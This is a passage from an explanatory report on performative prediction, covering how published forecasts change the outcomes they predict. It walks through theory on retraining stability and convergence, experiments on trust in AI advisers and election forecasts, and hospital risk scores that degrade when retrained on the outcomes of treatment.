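Here x is what the forecaster knows about a case, p is the forecast, y is the outcome (1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't), and ε is a small tolerance. Each test c gives some cases more weight than others. For example, a test might give more weight to banks with little cash, to check that the forecasts for them are not too high or too low on average.

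Perdomo's guarantee that an algorithm can find accurate forecasts, however abruptly people react, holds for a wide range of these tests. Unlike earlier results, it covers the common case in which school counsellors give extra help to any student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed threshold. With n observations, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as fast as it does for events that forecasts do not affect.

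The proof starts from algorithms that keep their average errors small even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so this part should also cover readers whose trust changes from month to month. Perdomo's next step, which turns the algorithm's successive forecasts into a single predictor, assumes that people's reactions stay the same. Still, a forecaster can keep an accurate record when people remember its earlier answers.

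An accurate record of this kind is weak evidence that the forecasts are good. Perdomo shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a predictor that passes the appropriate tests is also performatively stable, meaning it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. In the bank example with t at 0.5, a forecaster who always announces 0.9 is stable. A rival whose unpublished forecast was always 0.1 has a squared error of 0.73 over the same months and seems very inaccurate. But if depositors had read the rival's forecasts instead, the rival would have been right and most of the runs would not have happened.

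Perdomo himself objects that a stable predictor can have a much larger error than one that steers events. For example, his randomising forecaster passes every test that varies smoothly with the forecast but explains none of the variation in outcomes.

These tests cannot tell designers of oracles, who want to avoid steering, whether a predictor steers. Perdomo points out that the outcomes look as if they had been drawn from the predictor's own probabilities, so someone who saw only the data might conclude that it had no influence and was "just a great predictor". To learn whether it steers, the designers would need to see what happens when people read a different forecast, or none.

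### How people respond to forecasts and AI advice

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how an adviser's record affects trust. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about science and probability, and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model argued against every student's original answer.

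The adviser persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so even an adviser that had always been wrong kept some influence. A previously reliable adviser could also easily mislead students. Of the 24 it tried to talk into a false answer, 96% accepted it.

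An adviser's record affected how persuasive it was only when students learned the correct answers. Without this feedback, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. This is worrying for forecasts that influence their own outcomes, because the feedback is then unreliable too. A depositor who checks March's warning will find that the run happened, even if the warning helped cause it.

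Jones and colleagues also found that people tended to trust the AI from the start and lose trust when they saw it make mistakes. In another of their experiments, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and the AI advisers gained more from a good record than the human advisers did. People might therefore trust a new AI forecaster enough for its forecast to cause a panic, even before it has a track record.

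*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates a quantity close to t, the weight that people give to AI advice when they revise their own forecasts. It was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79) for "enterprise AI" and 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) for "personal AI", though both intervals are wide. Another measure of reliance was 0.41 for personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. These figures suggest that people take AI forecasts about as seriously as an expert's, at least when revising an estimate, which is easier than moving their savings.

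Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) suspected in *Projecting Confidence* that forecasts of a likely winner discourage people from voting. They first showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Those who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5%, while those who read that she had an 87% chance of winning, based on the same polls, expected 64.6%.

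The researchers then had 1,171 people play a voting game. Players could pay $1 to vote for their team, and they gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw a randomly chosen forecast of their team's chances. Moving the forecast 20 points away from even odds reduced voting by 3.4%, and moving it 40 points reduced voting by 6.9%. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect. The game had only five rounds, and players reacted about as strongly in the later rounds as in the earlier ones, although the forecasts were worthless.

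These effects would be large enough to matter in a close election if they carried over to real voters. But voting in the game cost a dollar and took no time, and lower turnout changes the result only if one side stays home more than the other.

Westwood and colleagues also describe an error by a forecaster with a real reputation. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the election forecasting website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and the yield on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The researchers conclude that such forecasts were still influential after their widely criticised performance in 2016. This is plausible, but some traders may have misread the same early counts themselves.

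Naito and Shirado come closest to showing a predictor improve its own record. In their last study, 201 people played the box game for five rounds and saw the results after each one. For half of them, the system always predicted they would take only Box B, and for the other half, it always predicted they would take both. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, even though its predictions never changed.

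The improvement came from the group that the system predicted would take both boxes. That prediction left Box B empty, so players who realized this had good reason to take the dollar in Box A too. However, participants' estimates of the system's accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout. Naito and Shirado suggest that outside observers might be more impressed by the improved record, but they did not test this.

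None of the studies cited here measures the full loop, in which a track record creates trust, trust changes the outcome, and the outcome improves the record. In Jones and colleagues' quiz, the students' beliefs couldn't change the right answers, and the forecasters in the voting game started with no record. An experiment could measure the full loop by having groups of people act as depositors in an imaginary bank. The researchers would give each group a forecaster with a randomly chosen record, let the group's withdrawals determine whether the bank failed, and measure after every round how much people trusted the next forecast.

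## Where does a predictor end up when it is retrained again and again on data it has influenced?

A forecaster learns from the behavior of depositors, who have learned from its record. Companies usually retrain a predictive model periodically on recent data, because the world changes and the old model becomes less accurate. If the old model influenced those data, the new one is trained partly on its effects.

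In the simplest version of the bank, customers react only to the current forecast, and they withdraw 10 + b × forecast, as a percentage of deposits. Suppose b is 0.5 and nobody publishes a forecast in the first month, so customers withdraw 10%. The operators fit a model to that month's data, and it forecasts 10%. When they publish this forecast, customers withdraw 15%, so the next model forecasts 15%, and customers then withdraw 17.5%. Each retraining halves the forecast's remaining distance to 20%.

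Retraining stops changing the forecast at 20%, which is this bank's self-consistent forecast and twice the untouched outcome. Only the first model predicted the untouched outcome, because only it learned from a month without a forecast. Its 10% forecast was 5 points too low once people had read it, and retraining corrected this error because it led later models to include their own influence.

For other values of b, the forecasts approach s/(1 − b), as long as b is between −1 and 1. The untouched outcome is 10% in every row of this table.

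| Feedback strength, b | First four forecasts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 10, 12, 12.4, 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 10, 18, 24.4, 29.5 | 50 |

The starting point hardly matters. If the operators had first published a forecast of 80%, with b at 0.5, starting there would add less than 0.1 points to the forecast after ten retrainings. Retraining therefore removes nearly all the influence of any particular old model, but 10 of the final 20 points still come from there always having been some model.

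### Stable models and optimal models

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt worked out the general theory in 2020 in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that introduced the term to machine learning. (The later article by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner has the same main title.) They describe the world's reaction with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that the world produces after a model with parameters θ is deployed. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In the bank example, the map takes a model that forecasts 10% and returns months in which customers withdraw 15%. The map depends only on the currently deployed model, so the same model always produces the same data.

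Repeated retraining, which the paper calls repeated risk minimization, follows the rule

θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ(current))

This rule leaves a performatively stable model unchanged, because such a model is already the best fit to the data it produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error of all models when each is judged on the data it would produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. The operators only have to retrain a model once to see whether it changes, but to confirm that it is optimal they would need to know how the world would react to every alternative.

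The paper illustrates the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same mathematics can describe bank runs. Suppose half of all banks are weak and half are strong. Without forecasts, a weak bank would have a 70% chance of a run this year and a strong one a 30% chance. Each percentage point that a forecast is above or below 50% moves the real probability a quarter of a point in the same direction. The results for weak banks are below, and those for strong banks are the mirror image.

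| Model | Forecast for a weak bank | Actual chance of a run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the untouched outcome | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Performatively stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Performatively optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model's forecast is 10 points too high, but its average error is the lowest of the three. Its exaggerated forecasts cause runs at weak banks and prevent them at strong ones, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. The model that predicts the outcome that would have occurred without its influence has the highest error. Neither definition, stable or optimal, therefore helps a designer who wants to leave out the predictor's influence, and aiming for the optimal model would be worse than aiming for the stable one.

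### When does retraining settle down?

*Performative Prediction* gives a condition under which retraining reaches a stable model. It involves three quantities:

- The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can change per unit of change in the model. The paper measures changes in data with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one dataset into the other.
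- The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the error can change when the model or a data point moves by one unit. (It is unrelated to the feedback strength b.)
- The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature that the error can have. If γ is large, the error rises steeply on either side of the best model.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ. The proof compares what happens to two different models, a distance r apart:

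1. If the operators deploy each model in turn, the two resulting datasets differ by at most εr.
2. For any candidate model, the slope of the average error on one dataset therefore differs from the slope on the other by at most βεr.
3. The best model for the first dataset sits at the bottom of its error curve, where the slope is zero. On the second dataset's curve, the slope at that same point is at most βεr. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the bottom of the second curve is at most βεr/γ away.

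Retraining has therefore brought the two models closer together, from r to at most (εβ/γ)r. If we take the two models to be one version of the forecaster and its successor, this means that the steps between versions keep shrinking, and the forecasts converge. There also can't be two different stable models, because retraining would leave the distance between them as it was. (Mathematicians know this argument as Banach's fixed-point theorem.)

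For the bank, where the model is a single number and the error is squared, β and γ are equal and ε is the absolute value of b, so the condition holds when b is between −1 and 1. The stable and optimal models are also close to each other when influence is weak. The paper shows that they are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the error on a data point can change when the point moves by one unit.

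Beyond the bound, retraining may never settle. At the bank with the panicky managers, where b was −1.5, the forecasts kept alternating between 10% and 0%. If b is 1.2, the forecasts rise from 10% to 22%, 36%, 54%, 74% and 99%, and after that customers withdraw everything.

The other conditions matter too. If the error is a straight line, the best model is always at one end of the permitted range, and a tiny change in the data can move it to the other end. The paper gives an example in which the model jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly it influences the data.

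The theorem also fails when people's behaviour jumps suddenly. Suppose customers withdraw everything if the forecast is below 50%, but withdraw nothing if it is 50% or higher, because the government then guarantees all deposits. Retraining alternates between forecasts of 0% and 100%, each completely wrong. Even the performatively optimal forecast, 50%, is wrong by 50 points. Such jumps are common. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that doctors cause them when they treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a certain level.

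Even without jumps, strong influence makes a stable model hard to find. One usually exists, but researchers have proved that finding it is PPAD-hard. An efficient general method would also solve a class of problems, including finding equilibria in games, that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this difficulty in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* by letting the operators choose at random among several models. They consider no-regret training methods, whose average error over many rounds comes close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. They prove that a random choice among all the models such a method has produced is approximately stable, no matter how people react.

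Fitting each forecast to all the months so far is a method of this kind. At the bank with the government guarantee, it gives forecasts of 0, 100, 50, 33, 50, 40, 50, 43 and so on, approaching 50%. Customers withdraw everything when the forecast is slightly below 50%, which happens about half the time, and nothing when it is at 50%. No fixed forecast would have had a much lower error over those months, so the mixture counts as stable, but each forecast is still wrong by about 50 points. A stable mixture is useful because it stops the operators from continually reacting to their own effects, but it doesn't help this bank's manager predict withdrawals.

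Random mixtures can also require many deployments. The paper on minimal deployments gives the example of a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can introduce a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo describe a method whose number of deployments grows with the logarithm of the desired precision, while earlier methods needed exponentially more. If the influence is below or exactly at the 2020 theorem's limit, the operators can average the models in the mixture to get a single stable one.

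### Limited data and a simulation

The theorem assumes that the operators can see exactly how the world reacts to each model. With limited data, *Performative Prediction* requires the sensitivity to be below half the earlier limit. With high probability, retraining then brings the model close to the stable one and keeps it there, but the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of features describing each case.

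*The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026), which covers several predictors that influence one another's data, gives a simpler rule for imperfect retraining. If retraining without error multiplies distances by α, and each round adds an error of up to η, the models end up within η/(1 − α) of their equilibrium. The same training error can therefore leave forecasts further from equilibrium when feedback is stronger. If each retraining of the bank's model is off by at most one point, its forecasts end up within 2 points of 20% when b is 0.5, and within 5 points of 50% when b is 0.8.

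The 2020 paper tested its theorem in a simulation of credit scoring. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict loan default from ten features, using the records of 18,357 borrowers from a public dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. They assumed that applicants would change three of these features to look safer: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had. Applicants changed a feature more when the classifier gave it more weight, and the sensitivity ε controlled the size of the changes.

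The classifier became stable after a few retrainings when ε was small, but never did when ε was large. In a version with only two features, the researchers plotted the successive classifiers and saw them jump back and forth. The theoretical limit on ε seems stricter than necessary. The paper also tested a gradual form of retraining, which adjusts the model by one small step per round. This converged for small values of ε, even though none of the values met the theorem's condition for gradual retraining.

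The simulation provides little evidence about predictions that come true because somebody made them. Applicants could change how they looked to the lender, but the researchers assumed that this had no effect on whether they would default. The classifier therefore influenced the descriptions of borrowers but not the outcome. The applicants also behaved according to a formula that the researchers had chosen.

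### What survives when influence is strong

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied what happens when the model's influence is larger than the stable signal. He assumes that the average outcome is s + b × forecast, as in the bank example, but lets s differ from one case to another, so that there might be a different s for each bank. He then changes what training rewards. Training minimises

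(forecast − outcome)² + d × forecast²

where d is a penalty on large forecasts. Developers usually add such a penalty to stop a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data, but here its purpose is to weaken the feedback. For a given average outcome, the best forecast is now that outcome divided by 1 + d, so retraining follows the rule

next forecast = (s + b × current forecast) / (1 + d)

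The forecasts converge to s/(1 + d − b) if the absolute value of b is less than 1 + d. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge, however strong the influence. The following table shows the bank with s = 10 and b = 1.2.

| Penalty, d | First four forecasts | Limit of the forecasts | Withdrawals at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | none below 100 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 7.1, 13.3, 18.5, 23.0 | 50 | 70 |
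| 1.2 | 4.5, 7.0, 8.4, 9.1 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 3.3, 4.7, 5.2, 5.4 | 5.6 | 16.7 |

The final forecast depends on a penalty, d, that the operators chose, so the untouched outcome can't be inferred from the forecast alone. The forecast also doesn't match what happens once people read it. With d at 0.4, the forecast is 50% and customers withdraw 70%. If d equals b, as in the row with a penalty of 1.2, the final forecast equals the untouched outcome, s, but the operators would have to know b to choose that penalty. Hardt shows that s and b can sometimes be worked out from successive retrainings.

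The forecasts do keep their ranking. Suppose three banks have stable signals of 3, 6 and 12, and b is 1.2 for all of them. The forecasts settle at 15, 30 and 60 if d is 0.4, and at 1.7, 3.3 and 6.7 if d is 2. Either way, the third bank's forecast is four times the first bank's, as it would be if nobody had published anything. Hardt describes this as converging to the direction of the stable signal.

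When only the ranking matters, the operators can also skip the penalty and rescale the whole set of forecasts to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proves that this recovers the direction of the stable signal for any positive b, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction. On a website where clicks depend 90% on how the model ranks items and 10% on their quality, he says, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. But if the first ranking has nothing to do with quality, so that its direction is at right angles to the stable signal, his formula guarantees that the model is less than 10 degrees from that signal only after 24 retrainings. A company that retrains monthly would need two years, during which quality might change.

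These results depend on several assumptions. The reaction must be proportional to the forecast, though Hardt extends this to probabilities if the reaction is proportional on the log-odds scale. The operators must have enough data, and a flexible enough model, to find the best forecast for each case. Every kind of case must keep appearing in the data. The model's forecasts may change how often each kind appears, but if they drive all the weakest banks out of business, there will be no new records of such banks to learn from.

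The most doubtful assumption is that b is the same for every case. Suppose a famous bank has a stable signal of 10 and a b of 1.2, because its customers follow the forecasts closely, while an obscure bank has a stable signal of 20 and a b of 0.2. Without forecasts, the obscure bank would lose twice as large a share of its deposits as the famous one. But with a penalty d of 0.4, the ranking is reversed, and the forecast settles at 50% for the famous bank and 16.7% for the obscure one. Raising the penalty to 2 restores the right order, with 5.6% and 7.1%, because differences in b matter less when the penalty is heavier. Hardt includes such differences in his theory and acknowledges that the stable forecasts are then no longer a simple rescaling of s.

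The influence may also change over time, for example because readers come to trust the forecaster more. Hardt shows that the starting model's effect still fades if b stays safely below 1 + d, and that the forecasts settle if s and b do. If s and b follow a cycle, such as the seasons, the forecasts settle into a cycle too. He adds that such changes are central to a 2026 paper by Lee and Zrnic on "partially performative" settings, where the world also drifts for reasons unrelated to the model.

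Growing trust makes the level even harder to interpret. If trust raises b from 0.2 to 0.8 over ten years and there is no penalty, retraining takes the forecast from 12.5% to nearly 50%, even though the bank itself hasn't changed. Someone who saw only the data might conclude that the bank was getting weaker.

### When the population remembers

So far in this section, customers have reacted only to the current forecast. Without it, they behave as if no forecast had ever been published, no matter how many models came before. If b is 0.5 and retraining has settled at 20%, customers who see no forecast this month withdraw 10%. Excluding the present answer therefore gives the same result as excluding the whole history. Repeated retraining reaches a different result only because it learns from months in which people read the forecast. The two exclusions give different results when earlier forecasts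 have lasting effects.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the 2020 theory to cover this. They replace the distribution map with a transition map, in which the new data depend on both the deployed model and the previous state of the population:

new data = Tr(previous data; model)

To see what difference this makes, suppose that withdrawals, as a percentage of deposits, are

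withdrawals = 10 + 0.3 × this month's forecast + 0.3 × last month's withdrawals

The last term is there because people who see others withdraw money become nervous themselves. This differs from the earlier bank with a memory, whose customers remembered only last month's forecast. Here a forecast can affect withdrawals long after everyone has forgotten it. If it raises March's withdrawals, these raise April's, which raise May's.

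The operators retrain every month, so each forecast equals the previous month's withdrawals, and both settle at 25%. If the operators then erase a single forecast, customers withdraw 17.5%. If nobody had ever published a forecast, they would withdraw 14.3%, which is more than 10% because withdrawals cause some further withdrawals even without a forecaster. A counterfactual oracle, trained only on rare erasures, would settle at a forecast of 16.4%, which is much closer to 14.3% than the retrained forecaster's 25%.

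If the forecaster stopped publishing for good, withdrawals would fall from 25% to 17.5%, 15.3%, 14.6% and 14.4% over the next four months, ending within 0.1 points of the untouched outcome. A long silence would remove most of the forecasts' influence at this bank because nervousness fades quickly. If the last coefficient were 0.9, so that a month's withdrawals had a much more lasting effect, about nine-tenths of the forecasts' accumulated influence would remain after one silent month and more than a quarter after twelve.

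Memory also makes it harder for retraining to settle. Brown and colleagues define the sensitivity ε so that it limits the effect of both the model and the previous data, and prove that retraining converges if

ε × (1 + β/γ) < 1

where β and γ have the same meanings as before. For squared error, β/γ is 1, so ε must be below a half, compared with 1 in a world without memory. They show with an example much like this bank that the stricter limit is necessary. If both coefficients in the formula above were 0.6, neither effect alone would prevent convergence, but together they would raise withdrawals by 1.2 points for every point last month, and retraining would drive the forecast upwards until customers had withdrawn everything.

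When the condition holds, retraining leads to what Brown and colleagues call a stable pair: a population that no longer changes as long as the operators keep the same model, and a model that best fits that population. They also prove that a stable pair is close to the best long-run choice if the influence is weak. "Best" again means the lowest error after people have reacted, not the least influence.

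Brown and colleagues also analyse delayed retraining, in which the operators keep each model until the population has almost finished adjusting to it, then fit a new one. If the bank's operators do this after a long period without forecasts, the first model forecasts 14.3%, the untouched outcome. If customers fully adjust to each model before the next is fitted, the second forecasts 20.4%, the third 23.0% and the fourth 24.2%. The limit is 25%, as it was with monthly retraining. Waiting gives the operators a more settled picture of how people react to each model, but each new model is still fitted to data that the previous one influenced.

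Brown and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation with the same credit data as before. They divided the applicants into three groups. One responded to the current classifier, one to the previous classifier, and one to the classifier before that. The delayed method updated the classifier only every third round, after the slowest group had caught up. It needed fewer retrainings to become stable at the weaker levels of influence, but more rounds in total.

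The fastest group also gained a temporary advantage, though all three groups had started with identical records. Over the first ten rounds, the classifier judged members of the fastest group unlikely to default more often than members of the slowest, by about 2.4% with ordinary retraining and 2.1% with the delayed method. Brown and colleagues concluded that neither method was clearly fairer.

They also acknowledge a weakness in this line of work. An institution can choose how it measures error, but it has no clear way to verify that people's reactions follow any fixed rule, let alone measure how sensitive they are. They suggest treating the theorems as conditional statements: simple retraining is reasonable if people's reactions are not too sensitive to the model or to the past.

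### When the dataset remembers

The operators may also keep old records after customers have stopped caring about old forecasts. Unlike memory in the population, which changes what customers do this month, this memory in the dataset changes only what the next model learns from.

In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train each new model on a weighted combination of the data from earlier deployments. Their assumptions differ somewhat from those of the 2020 paper, including in how they measure how far the data move. Under these assumptions, a single number measures how strongly the model and the data affect each other, and ordinary retraining is guaranteed to converge if that number is below 1. Averaging the data from the last two deployments raises this threshold to 2/√3, or about 1.155. In the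 2020 framework, ordinary retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ per round, and they prove that no method that reuses old data in this way can guarantee a factor below half of that.

The bank with the panicky managers shows why old data can help. If the operators train on all the months so far, not just the last one, the high and low months cancel out. The forecasts are then 0%, 10%, 5%, 4.2%, 4.1% and 4.0%, so they quickly reach the self-consistent answer of 4%.

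Khorsandi and colleagues found a similar benefit in their own credit-scoring simulation, where applicants with a high predicted risk were more likely to have some of their features redrawn at random, as if they had been rejected and had submitted a different application. The researchers measured how much the applicants' reaction to a classifier changed its error. Training on the last two deployments rather than one cut this change nearly in half, particularly in the early rounds. Longer windows helped further, but by less and less, and they took more time and memory.

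Pooling sometimes slows convergence. At the bank where b is 0.5, the forecasts rise steadily towards 20%, so there are no swings to cancel out and old data only slow the rise. A forecaster who trains on all the months so far forecasts 10%, 12.5%, 13.8%, 14.5% and 15.1%, and is still at 18.9% after a hundred retrainings, whereas one who uses only the latest month has passed 19% by the fifth. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about what a method can guarantee in the worst case.

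In that example, slow convergence is an advantage for someone who wants the untouched outcome, since the forecast stays nearer to 10% for longer, but it still moves toward 20%. Khorsandi and colleagues state that their methods have the same stable points as ordinary retraining, and the bank example shows why. Once the operators have published 20% for many months, customers have withdrawn 20% in nearly all of the months in the dataset, and averaging these months gives 20% again. More records make the average more precise, but they also come from months that the forecast influenced. The one month without a forecast is still in the dataset, but it counts for less with every month the operators add.

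They could prevent this by giving the data from before the first forecast a fixed share of the weight. The forecasts would settle at 13.3% if that share were a half, and at 10.5% if it were nine-tenths. But after ten years, most of the weight would be on records of customers who may have closed their accounts, at a bank that may have changed its business. A forecast that relied on those records would leave out much more than the forecaster's influence.

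## What has happened when risk scores were retrained on outcomes they had changed?

Hospitals have a real version of the imaginary bank's problem. Many use risk scores to help doctors decide whom to treat. These scores estimate a patient's chance of a bad outcome from facts such as age and blood pressure. If treatment prevents the bad outcome, the next version of the score is trained on a record in which the patient looks as if they had been safe all along.

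Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 similar patients a year, and 40% of them will have a serious complication without treatment. Treatment lowers the risk to 10%. Doctors did not treat these patients before the hospital had a score, so a score fitted to the old records is correctly 40%. The hospital treats anyone with a score above 20%, and every year it retrains the score on the previous year's patients.

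| Year | Score | Do doctors treat? | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 400 |

In year 2 the score is 10% because treatment worked in year 1. Doctors stop treating, the risk returns to 40%, and the score alternates between 10% and 40% from then on. The hospital averages 250 complications a year, compared with 100 if it had kept its first score. Retraining can't reach a self-consistent score because none exists. Any score above 20% leads to a risk of 10%, and any other score leads to a risk of 40%.

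Training on all past years, which stabilized the bank with the panicky managers, helps only a little here. The score soon settles between 20% and 25%, and doctors treat patients in two years out of three, so the average number of complications falls to 200.

A rule without a sudden threshold would let the score settle, but at a level that leaves many high-risk patients untreated. Suppose doctors treat everyone when the score is 40%, half of the patients when it is 20%, and so on in proportion. Retraining then converges to a score of 22.9%. That score is accurate, since 229 patients have complications, but doctors treat only 57% of these high-risk patients.

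### Updating after treatment

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, 2020) analysed retraining on outcomes that earlier scores had changed, which they call naive updating. They assume that doctors always intervene more when the score is higher, so a high score in one round produces a low score in the next. If the doctors' reaction varies smoothly with the score, there is exactly one score that retraining would leave unchanged. But if they react too strongly, retraining ends up alternating between two scores, as it did with the panicky managers.

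Their paper is theoretical, with small constructed examples and no patient data. In one example, a score shows that a certain drug raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer patients need emergency care. A score fitted to the original prescriptions and the later admissions then underestimates the drug's danger. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the score can make it perform worse. A more exact method fits the misleading pattern more closely, so a hospital that compares the two versions may reject the one fitted by the more exact method.

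One suggestion in the paper is to keep the old score in use and add the new one to it. In the hospital example, doctors would still treat patients because the first score is 40%, and the second score, fitted to treated patients, would show a remaining risk of 10%. This prevents the alternation as long as the first score stays accurate. But in more complicated cases the successive scores can behave chaotically, and this part of the paper did not go through peer review.

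Akhil Vaid and colleagues then simulated the problem with records of 130,000 admissions to intensive care. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), they tried three arrangements:

- A hospital uses a model that predicts death and then retrains it. After one retraining, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it correctly leaves unflagged.
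- A hospital uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, and later builds a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital introduces both models at once. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

In the second arrangement, the model that predicts death had no predecessor, but its training data already contained the effects of a model that predicts kidney injury, because treating kidney injury also changes who dies. A hospital that removed only the effects of a model's own past predictions from the data would leave the other model's effects in.

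HealthDay (2023) reported that no way of updating the models maintained their performance in every case. The study used real admissions but simulated the models' effects on them, so the losses in performance depend on how the researchers assumed doctors would react. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* includes a recommendation that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected.

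### A harmful score that passes its tests

The score in the first example at least produces an obvious warning, because it keeps contradicting itself. Doctors sometimes use scores the opposite way, giving a scarce or unpleasant treatment only to patients who are likely to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy helped most.

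The following numbers are invented. Half the patients have each kind of tumour, and the hospital treats only those whose predicted chance of surviving six months is above 50%. The last column gives the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

| Policy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Overall survival | AUC |
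|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow tumours | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

A model's AUC can improve even when one patient in ten dies because of the new treatment policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, in which doctors treated either everybody or nobody before the model was introduced. They prove that the AUC cannot fall in this setting if the treatment never harms anyone and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good prognosis.

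A calibration check, which compares predicted risks with actual rates, would reveal a problem here, because the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 20% do. But the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model. The retrained model would predict 20% survival and pass the check, and the hospital would have even less reason to treat these patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues studied a single deployment without retraining, but their result about calibration applies to this case. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has either changed no treatment decisions or changed only ones that made no difference to outcomes.

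Good scores can therefore look bad, as in the first year of the hospital example, when the score was 40% but only 10% of patients had complications. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this with a published model based on health records. The simulation assumed that doctors treated some of the patients the model flagged, and that treatment prevented some of the bad outcomes. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points and the model stayed the same, the share of bad outcomes it appeared to catch was off by about 40%, and the share of its alerts that appeared correct was off by about 65%.

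Ansari and colleagues propose to calculate what would have happened without the model:

risk without the model = observed risk − effect of the model on the risk

The model's effect on risk is the average effect of treatment on those who receive it, multiplied by the share who receive it, minus the same product from before the model was used. In the hospital example, treatment lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, and the share of patients treated rises from 0 to 100%. The model therefore lowers the risk by 30 points, so the risk without it is 10 + 30 = 40%.

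This recovers the right answer without denying anyone treatment, but the hospital must already know how well the treatment works. It cannot learn that from this year's records, because doctors treated everyone. Adding treatment to the model as a predictor does not solve the problem, because doctors tend to treat sicker patients and an ordinary model may therefore associate treatment with higher risk. The correction also removes only the present model's effects. If doctors were using an older score before this model was introduced, that score's effects remain in the baseline.

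*Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* recommends changing what the score predicts. Doctors in the hospital example would see two risks, 40% without treatment and 10% with it, so a year of good outcomes would not persuade them to stop treating patients. This too depends on a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect.

### Evidence from real records

In a 1997 study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, a model fitted to hospital records predicted that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. As *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* explains, doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which had lowered their risk. If doctors had used the model to send low-risk patients home, the asthma patients would have lost the care that made them low-risk. No earlier score had led doctors to treat these patients differently, so even data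 from before the first score may not show untreated risks.

Accuracy figures from deployed scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, had an AUC of only 0.63 at a large academic centre. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and produced alerts for 18% of hospital stays. In a preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) cite this evaluation and point out that a low AUC can mean either that a model is poor or that it has helped patients. Prevented cases can explain the poor figures only to the extent that doctors were acting on the alerts. A simpler explanation is that the model predicted badly in a new hospital.

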